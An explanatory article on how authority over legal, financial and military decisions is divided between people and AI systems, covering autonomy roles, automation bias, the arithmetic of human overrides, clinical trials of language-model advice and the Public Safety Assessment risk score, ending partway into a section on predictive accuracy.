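# How people and AI systems share authority over legal, financial and military decisions

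## What does it mean to divide a decision between a person and an AI system?

When people and AI systems share authority, software handles part of a decision while a person or an institution stays answerable for the result. Courts, banks and armed forces all work this way to some degree. Judges in many American courts see a computed risk score before they set bail. Lenders use software to sort loan applications before an officer reviews them, and some warships carry guns that can fire on an incoming missile before a sailor could react.

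Two kinds of software are involved, and evidence about one may not hold for the other. A decision-support system ranks, predicts or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Examples include credit scores and risk assessment instruments, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions without approval of each one. For example, it might compare savings accounts, open the best one and move the money. Agents are new to finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that more than half of the firms answering a recent industry survey were piloting or deploying them, though mostly for narrow tasks and under human oversight. Similar surveys two years earlier had found almost no firms doing so.

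### Authority, accountability, responsibility and liability

Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a case, including the power to block or reverse a decision. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit, and it usually requires that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. One person often has all four, which is why people use the words interchangeably.

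Decision authority, accountability, legal liability and blame for the same decision can fall on different parties. Suppose a café owner asks her bank for a £20,000 loan. The bank uses a scoring model rented from a software company, and the model lowers her score because her earnings dipped for eighteen months while she was on maternity leave. It recommends refusal. A loan officer could override the recommendation but signs the refusal, so the officer had decision authority. The bank's head of lending is accountable, because she has to explain the refusal to the regulator. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, the bank as a company is liable and pays. Now suppose an engineer at the software company had noticed how the model treated maternity leave and kept quiet to meet a launch date. Much of the blame then belongs to the engineer, who had no say over the loan, doesn't answer to a banking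 regulator and will probably never have to pay the café owner anything.

Small changes to this example would change who has authority and who is to blame. If the file had explained the gap and the officer had read it and signed anyway, the officer would share the blame. If the bank had switched off the override, the officer would still have signed but would have had no authority over the decision. Whoever set the cut-off score months before would have held the real power.

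Authority can also be divided within a single decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that applies equally well to a bank, treats authority as specific to each action. Under this framework, a party may have the right to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop or escalate, and having one of these rights does not determine whether it has the others. For example, a junior loan officer may be free to refuse any loan but need a manager's approval to grant a large one.

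Writers on AI agents disagree about what is transferred when someone delegates a task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such delegation fails, defines delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes responsibility and accountability. This wider definition works when a bank hires a contractor, but it fits poorly when the delegate is software, because a program can't be fined or ordered to pay. A bank can give an agent the power to act, but people and companies have to remain answerable for what it does. Mills likewise holds that UK financial firms remain responsible for their services even when someone else supplies the model or agent.

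### The steps of a decision

A decision of this kind has five steps: a person or an AI system gathers the information, forms the options, chooses among them, acts on the choice and later reviews it. Engineers have long used a similar list. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separated acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. Courts and banks also need review as a separate step, because an appeal or a complaint can undo the choice.

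In the café owner's case, the software collects her bank statements, estimates the risk and gives the officer two options, which are to refuse or to offer £5,000 at a high rate. The officer chooses refusal and the software sends the letter. Formally, the officer made the decision, but the screen never showed a third option, £20,000 repaid over seven years instead of five, which might have suited both sides. The officer therefore never rejected that option, and a complaints team that checks whether the officer chose sensibly between the two options shown will not find it.

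*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* argues in general terms that formal authority and actual influence can be separate, because whoever controls the evidence and the available options can shape a decision without any right of final approval. Setting the options is the most direct way to gain such influence, but an organisation's rules can also confer it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that a machine's outputs can acquire authority from procedure, although the machine holds no office. If a bank requires officers to justify in writing any departure from a system's score, but not a decision to follow it, the bank gives the score weight that no policy document mentions. People also begin to defer to a system after seeing it perform well, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes the result as an informal authority that develops regardless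 of the formal hierarchy.

Which step the software takes over also matters. According to *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), automation that gathers or analyses information can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only about 70% reliable. Automation that makes the choice or carries out the action depends much more on people trusting it to the right degree, because they must either comply or refuse, whereas an analysis only informs their thinking. That evidence comes from older automation with fairly distinct stages. A present-day language model that summarises a loan file gathers information, analyses it and quietly narrows the options in one fluent paragraph, so it would be rash to assume that it could be just as unreliable and still help.

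### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies AI agents by which of five roles the user has. Mills adopted these roles for retail finance. The definitions and examples below come from the Review's chapter on the "autonomy spectrum".

| Role of the person | What the AI does | What the person does | Example in retail finance |
|---|---|---|---|
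| Operator | Helps with a defined task on demand | Directs the work and completes it | AI summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Plans and acts together with the AI | Both compare savings products and refine the list |
| Consultant | Compares options, recommends actions or prepares decisions | Gives guidance | AI builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
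| Approver | Prepares or initiates actions | Authorises key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Acts continuously within boundaries set in advance | Monitors outcomes | AI executes approved actions and logs them |

Mills describes the role in the consultant row in two ways. In the chapter on the spectrum, the human is the consultant and the AI leads. In the executive summary and at the head of a table of business uses, the AI recommends and the human decides. Law firms have repeated both versions. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* describes the human as deciding, while *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, a Skadden briefing by Kirk, Toms and colleagues, describes the AI as leading with guidance from the human.

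An earlier scale may have added to the confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) prints the Feng levels alongside a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues. The second level of the Morris scale is "AI as a consultant", in which the AI contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas the Feng levels use "consultant" for the human.

The two wordings put decision authority in different places. A person who decides can reject the recommendation, and then nothing happens. Feng and colleagues' consultant can pause the agent, comment and ask for changes, but the agent does the revising, and the consultant may have no way to take over the work. Feng and colleagues' version matches the Review's own chapter and is the better one to keep. The choice matters because Mills judges that the UK's rules on senior managers' accountability work well up to and including the consultant level, which is easier to accept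 if the human decides than if the human only advises.

The line between consultant and approver is clearer. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. It asks a consultant what the report should look like, whereas it shows an approver a format it has already picked and waits for approval. An observer gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch, but can't change the agent's course except by stopping it. Mills gives observers a little more power. According to the Review, they step in when a system moves outside its agreed limits.

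All five versions of that agent run on the same model with the same tools. Feng and colleagues' main argument is that how much an agent does without its user is a design choice, and greater capability does not force it upwards. A very capable agent that must ask before each action still has low autonomy. Mills adds that putting a better AI model into an already automatic process changes the quality of the answers but not the human role. This distinction is useful for lending, where computers have refused applications automatically for years.

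Three cases show how much the roles differ. A judge who reads a risk score before setting bail is an operator, because the instrument supplies an estimate on request while the judge runs the hearing and makes the order. In one of the Review's examples, from small-business lending, the AI recommends decisions and underwriters guide it on unusual cases, so the underwriters are consultants. The US Navy's Phalanx gun defends a ship against missiles in the last seconds of their flight. In automatic mode, it can search, track and fire without approval of each shot. The crew decide when to switch that mode on and can order the gun to hold fire, so they are observers while it runs. Phalanx long predates today's AI agents, so a system's place on the scale doesn't indicate how modern its software is.

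### In the loop, on the loop, and the older scales

The engineering and military terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe some of the same roles. The Review's glossary defines "human-in-the-loop" as a design in which a person must review or approve the AI's outputs before anyone acts on them, which makes that person the final decision-maker. A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. Operators and collaborators are in the loop, while observers are on it. An approver is in the loop for the key steps and on it for everything in between, which may include most of an agent's choices. Whether a consultant is in or on the loop depends on which of Mills's two wordings applies.

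These ways of dividing a decision build on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment. MITRE, an American research organisation, reprints the version that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

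The old scale makes one important distinction that the five roles do not, between levels 5 and 6. If a distracted officer does not respond, a payment is held up at level 5 but goes through at level 6. The officer could loosely be described as an approver in both cases.

Critics doubt that a single scale can describe how people and AI systems share control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the ten levels assume more automation must mean less human control, and proposed measuring the two separately and aiming for plenty of both. For example, an agent can pay every bill unaided while its owner can still cap each payment at £200, see the list in advance and cancel any item. Jamieson and Skraaning went further and questioned whether level scales predict anything useful for the design of highly automated systems. This is a good reason not to read the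 five roles as grades of safety. The roles describe who does what, and judging whether a given split works well requires separate evidence.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that a person can lose control of a low-level task while keeping control at a higher level. For example, the owner of the bill-paying agent no longer controls the date of each payment, but she may control her monthly budget better than before, provided that someone notices when the agent goes wrong.

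### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt. A loan officer shows this bias by signing a refusal because the score is low, even though the maternity leave on file is a reason to doubt the score, or by overlooking an obvious fraud because no alert appeared. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject or discount the output of a system that does better than the alternative, often after seeing it make a mistake they would have forgiven in a colleague.

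A count of overrides doesn't show whether a person accepted wrong recommendations or rejected correct ones. Suppose a credit model misjudges 10 of 100 applications and an officer overrides it 10 times. If the officer overrides the model's 10 errors, all 100 decisions are correct, but if the officer overrides 10 correct judgments instead, 20 decisions are wrong, twice as many as with no officer.

Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Feng and colleagues think this is a particular risk when the user's role is to approve an agent's actions, since a user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever the agent submits. They argue that safety rules should take this into account, because if a careless click is all that separates an agent that needs approval from one that is only observed, the two carry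 similar risks. Institutions can't fix this simply by showing reviewers more of the machine's reasoning. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. It sets a stricter test for approval, in which the person must be able to inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and have real power to override the system.

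### Why institutions divide authority at all

Accuracy is one reason for an institution to accept the awkwardness of a mixed arrangement instead of letting whichever party does better decide alone. A model can weigh thousands of past loans consistently, while a loan officer may know that the street outside an applicant's café will reopen next month after a year of roadworks. When each has information that the other lacks, some combination of their judgments could be more accurate than either alone, although the combination the institution actually uses may not be.

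The need for speed, by contrast, favours giving the machine more authority. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* accepts that an AI system may have to act on its own, and even pre-empt its user, when a human cannot intervene in time, as with some decisions in a self-driving car. A ship's crew facing a missile has the same problem. In such cases people have to exercise their authority earlier, by setting the limits within which the system may act. Banks have more time, and Mills expects them to sort decisions by risk, with more automation for routine actions that are easy to reverse and firmer human control where the stakes for a customer are high.

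Legitimacy is a different kind of reason, because it would still apply if the machine were never wrong. A defendant can address a judge, who holds a public office and owes reasons for the order. Bank customers also care who decides. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Review, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that examined their finances and made recommendations. The figure fell to 30% for one that acted but asked permission each time, and to 20% for one that acted on its own to meet pre-set goals. Respondents were judging imagined products, so their answers are better evidence of present unease than of what people will eventually accept.

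Another reason to keep people in the decision is so that someone can be held to account. A regulator can question a head of lending and bar that person from the industry, and a military court can try an officer. Taking part also keeps people competent to answer for the decision. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) draws on economic research showing that an employer may sensibly refuse to delegate to an AI that is more accurate than the staff, because employees whose judgement no longer counts stop putting effort into it. For example, an underwriter who expects the model's answer to be used every time has little reason to telephone the applicant.

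These reasons conflict most sharply when a person has to sign off on the decision. A bank that wants fast decisions can have software assess applications and keep a human officer to approve them so that someone is accountable. If the officer handles sixty applications an hour, that leaves one minute for each, which is too little time to check them properly. The officer is then still accountable for the decisions but has lost most of the authority over them, which falls far short of what philosophers and regulators call meaningful human control.

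## When does a human right to overrule improve the result?

A loan officer with plenty of time for each file may still make worse decisions than the software would make alone, depending on what prompts the officer to overrule it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes the general mechanism. A risk assessment instrument predicts from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge sees those facts and others that were never recorded, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. But the judge also reacts to noise, meaning cues with little or no bearing on the outcome, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. Either kind of cue can prompt an override, and the judge may take either for insight.

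Spamann and Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, though it should have made no legal difference, and they paid little attention to the law. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which applied the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), describes a different experiment in which sympathy did not sway the judges, although they again paid little attention to the law. The amount of noise a professional adds therefore seems to vary by task.

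### Counting good and bad overrides

When a decision has only two possible answers, human overrides raise accuracy only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases that the person overrode. Suppose a person overrides *k* of a system's decisions, and the system was wrong in *w* of those cases. Reversing all *k* decisions corrects *w* errors and creates *k* − *w* new ones. The number of correct decisions therefore changes by *w* − (*k* − *w*), or 2*w* − *k*, which is positive only when *w* is more than half of *k*.

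Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 850 right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of its decisions. If 40 overrides correct an error and 60 create one, 850 + 40 − 60 = 830 decisions are right. If 60 correct an error and 40 create one, 870 are right.

The reviewer who lowers the total to 830 has real skill but still makes the results worse. The system is wrong 15% of the time, so someone who picked 100 cases at random would find only about 15 errors, while this reviewer found 40. The reviewer may also believe that the overrides help, since the 40 corrected cases are easy to remember. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the American bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

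The rule changes a little when there are more than two options. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so overruling may not improve the result even if the system is wrong in most of the overridden cases. It improves the result only if doctors correct a wrong diagnosis more often than they overrule a correct one.

A human right to overrule can improve the result even if most overrides are mistaken, provided the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the errors it causes. Suppose that paying out on a fraud costs a bank nine times as much as holding up an honest payment. An officer who stops a payment that the system approved saves nine units if it was a fraud and loses one if it was honest, so stopping it saves money on average whenever the chance of fraud is above one in ten.

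In all these versions, the person affects the result only by disagreeing with the system. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) gives a formal account of when a person and a system together can do better than either alone. A similar condition is central to that account: when the two agree, the combined answer must be the one they share. A bank that wants to know whether its officers improve its decisions should therefore check who was right in the cases where officer and system disagreed.

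### When a review is worth its cost

An institution also has to decide which cases a person should see at all. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *r* the error rate after a person has reviewed the case, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Leaving a case to the machine costs *mL* on average, while sending it to a reviewer costs *rL* + *c*. Review pays when

(*m* − *r*) × *L* > *c*.

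Suppose the machine errs in 4% of cases and the reviewer in 3%, an error costs £50,000 and a review costs £60. Review then reduces the expected loss from errors by 1% of £50,000, or £500 per case, for a net gain of £440. If a heavier workload raises the reviewer's error rate above 3.88%, review costs more than it saves, and at 4% it saves nothing. Review also costs more than it saves if an error costs only £5,000, because a reviewer with a 3% error rate then saves only £50 per case.

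*r* has to be measured under the reviewer's real working conditions, with the machine's answer on the screen and the usual number of files waiting. An officer's accuracy with a light workload and no recommendation in view is a different quantity.

An average error rate can also hide which cases are most worth reviewing. Suppose 32 of the machine's 40 errors in 1,000 cases are among the 200 cases it marks as uncertain, and 8 are among the other 800. If the reviewer errs in 3% of cases in either group, reviewing everything leaves 30 errors. Reviewing only the 200 uncertain cases leaves 14, with a fifth as many reviews. The reviewer would probably find the uncertain cases harder too, which would shrink this advantage.

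Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, has proposed a division of this kind for radiology. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team ran a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident. Under the proposal, the AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest and see its advice only when unsure.

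A scheme like this fails if the system makes confident mistakes, because nobody reviews them. An institution that uses one still needs people to check a random sample of the confident cases, if only to keep its estimate of *m* accurate.

### Experiments with earlier AI systems

Before language models became common advisers, most experiments showed people a prediction from a narrower system and let them make the final choice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Results were given as Hedges' *g*, which measures differences in standard deviations, with about 0.2 usually considered small and about 0.5 medium. On average, the combinations did better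 than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that Cabrera and others gave to the same pool of participants, using the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, below the AI. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. That fits the override arithmetic, but Vaccaro and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

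In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did the parts they were better at, and these were too few to show whether that helps. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence about AI advice followed by a human decision, which is the arrangement most courts and banks use.

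Participants also had little chance to learn when the advice was good. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 studies told any participants the right answers as they went along. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback on the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When people received both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the range of plausible values included zero. No study varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

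If feedback matters, banks and courts will struggle to provide it. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Professionals advised by language models

Much of the recent experimental evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can write test cases with known answers. An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results sobering because the 50 physicians gained almost nothing from a model that far outperformed them.

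Three later trials found clearer gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 physicians work with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease before and after showing them answers from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them.

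| Trial | Model | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 16 points above people without AI |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA, using Llama-4 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated from their counts) |

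The trials scored answers differently, so scores can only be compared within a row. People with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any trial, although the gap in Everett and colleagues' trial was small enough to be due to chance.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, while the physicians' final answers were right in 608, a gap of 36. The physicians kept a correct answer against a wrong one from CORA 31 times, but kept a wrong answer against a correct one 61 times. Only about a third of these refusals helped, and together they account for 30 of the 36. In the other six cases, physicians moved away from a correct answer that CORA had shared. The clinicians in the kidney trial also often failed to adopt correct advice. In 178 cases they began with a wrong diagnosis and GPT-5 offered the right one, but they accepted it in only 85. By contrast,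 a wrong suggestion spoiled just one of the 69 answers that had been right at the start.

In written test cases, everything relevant is already in the text, so the physician can't notice that the patient is limping or seems frightened of a relative. These trials probably understate what a right to overrule is worth in practice, because they keep the random errors in human judgment but remove most of the information that only the person would have. However, newer models outperform all the ones in the table, which makes useful overrides harder to find.

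Judges in real courtrooms have the missing information, but there is no obvious gain there either. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing judges a risk score made no significant difference to their error rates.

### Automation bias and time pressure

Physicians in the kidney and skin trials lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Researchers who deliberately give wrong advice see the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people accept advice they should reject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3%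 to 45.5% among the most experienced. The "AI" was a simulation, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

Training did not remove the problem when the adviser was a real language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after statistical adjustment. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

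Both experiments included far more errors than a bank or hospital would tolerate in a working system. They show how people respond to a wrong answer, but the total damage also depends on how often the system is wrong. The accuracy of Dratsch's most experienced readers fell by about 37 percentage points on cases with wrong advice. If a system gave wrong advice in only 2% of cases, the same drop would lower overall accuracy by less than one point, although those are the cases the reviewer is there to catch.

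Some evidence indicates that automation bias is milder in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's output, although the result would be similar if they had ignored it.

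Time pressure makes people rely more on the machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from image-analysis software. The experts worked under time pressure on half of the images. The software improved their performance overall, but they abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent, as hurried experts moved further towards the software's number. The experiment was small and did not involve a language model, but the distinction would matter wherever people set amounts, such as a credit limit or the length of a prison sentence, because a count of mistakes would not show whether they had grown.

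People sometimes follow advice they doubt. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. A judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom the system has labelled high-risk, because ignoring the label will look bad if the defendant offends again. More training won't help that judge much, since the hesitation comes from the penalty for going against the system and being wrong.

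### Explanations, warnings and committing first

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a possible reason for the result on explanations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. If software refuses a loan because a payslip is missing, the officer can check that in seconds, but checking a refusal based on the combined weight of a dozen factors would mean redoing the assessment.

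Some explanations make wrong answers more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, physicians rated whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the right one in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, a passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without doing so. Language models can also introduce errors through their analysis. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), reading a model's analysis raised participants' accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. However, analyses from all but one model also led some people to abandon correct answers, for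 instance by dwelling on a striking detail.

Telling people which answers to doubt seems more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer, based on the average assessment of three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings would also fail to flag any error that all the models share.

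Designers can instead make people commit to a view before they see the machine's answer, so that it doesn't shape their first impression. *AI Watchdog* concludes that such designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three such designs all failed. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing people to think first made automation bias worse.

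Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the AI's opinion first with physicians who committed to their own answer first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model was supposed to assess each case independently, but it seemed to drift towards the physician's opinion after reading it. A second opinion of that kind is worth less than it appears, so a system that asks people to commit first should keep their answers from the model until it has given its own.

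Even if committing to a decision before seeing the system's recommendation doesn't change anyone's mind, it also leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone. An institution needs that record to work out whether its reviewers are correcting the system's mistakes or the other way around.

### What a veto is worth when the system is better

As a system improves, a reviewer needs stronger evidence to overrule it. If the system is right in 85% of cases, the odds are 85 to 15 in its favour before the reviewer looks, so a warning sign justifies an override only if it appears about six times as often among the system's errors as among its correct decisions. If the system is right in 98% of cases, the sign must be 49 times as common among the errors. Few hunches are that reliable, but some evidence is, such as a phone call confirming that an applicant has already sold the business.

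Theoretical work gives similar results. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) models the combined error on each type of case as a weighted average of the person's and the algorithm's errors. It proves that the combination cannot beat the algorithm if the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type. An algorithm that is better on average may not meet this condition, because it can still do worse than the person on some types, such as businesses with seasonal income. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) uses a different model and shows that a person can still improve on a slightly more accurate algorithm, but within a much narrower range than when the person is more accurate.

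Human judgment can also be useful without a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems on over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or machines alone because the two made different kinds of error, which partly cancelled out. A bank could do something similar by feeding its officers' assessments into the score. But an officer whose opinion is only one input can no longer settle the case, and can hardly be held responsible for the result as if they had decided it.

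The usual reply is that a veto has purposes besides accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it makes sense to compare people and AI together with people alone. In sentencing, accuracy may not be the right measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges also weigh retribution and deterrence, so a judge who departs from a risk score has not necessarily misjudged the risk. There is also a practical argument for a veto. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of earlier research, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn that people who hand over more and more of their work lose the ability to step in when the system fails.

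These are good reasons for someone to keep the power to overrule, but they don't make a poor override any better. In the example of 1,000 cases, a reviewer whose overrides were mostly mistaken reduced the number of correct decisions by 20. An institution that keeps the veto for the sake of legitimacy should know how many correct decisions it is losing, and it can reduce that loss by asking reviewers to state their reasons. An officer who knows a fact missing from the file, or a judge pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, has a reason that the system could not have taken into account. A reviewer who looked at the same data and reached a different answer usually has no good reason to overrule a system with a better record.

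The power to stop the whole system is easier to defend than the power to overrule single decisions. A faulty software update can produce the same mistake in thousands of cases overnight, and a manager who notices that refusals have doubled can halt the system even if they judge individual applications no better than it does.

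## What happens when judges can overrule a risk score?

Judges and parole boards in the United States have consulted risk scores for decades when deciding on bail, sentences and early release. They make the final decision, so their rulings provide evidence about overrides in real cases.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at the first hearing after an arrest. Court staff look up the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record and add up points for three risks: missing a court date, being arrested for a new crime and being arrested for a violent one. The lecture slides *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2024) give the full scoring rule.

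| Recorded fact | Missing court | New crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or under |
| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 if both a misdemeanour and a felony | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 if three or more | 1, or 2 if three or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
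| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 if more than once | 1, or 2 if more than once | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

Staff then convert the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, and four or more points for violence raise a warning flag. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a court date last year. His total for missing court is 4 points, which converts to a score of 4, and his total for new crime is 7, which converts to 5. His 2 points for violence are too few for a flag. If prosecutors had dropped the pending charge a week earlier, his score for new crime would have been 3 instead of 5.

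A second step turns the scores into a recommendation. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction can write its own rules for this step to reflect its laws, resources and values, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the interim report on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The main choice there was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything up front. The recommendation therefore combines a prediction with a local judgment about how much risk to accept.

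A clerk could work out a PSA score on paper, though reports often call the tool "AI". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk assessment instruments in use are conventional statistical models. The PSA's points appear to be rounded results from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner publishes little about how it works, also seems to be close to a weighted sum. The only machine-learning tool they found in use belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex methods may not add much, since they help most with rich material such as text or images, and these tools use only a handful of facts.

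### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually judge these tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

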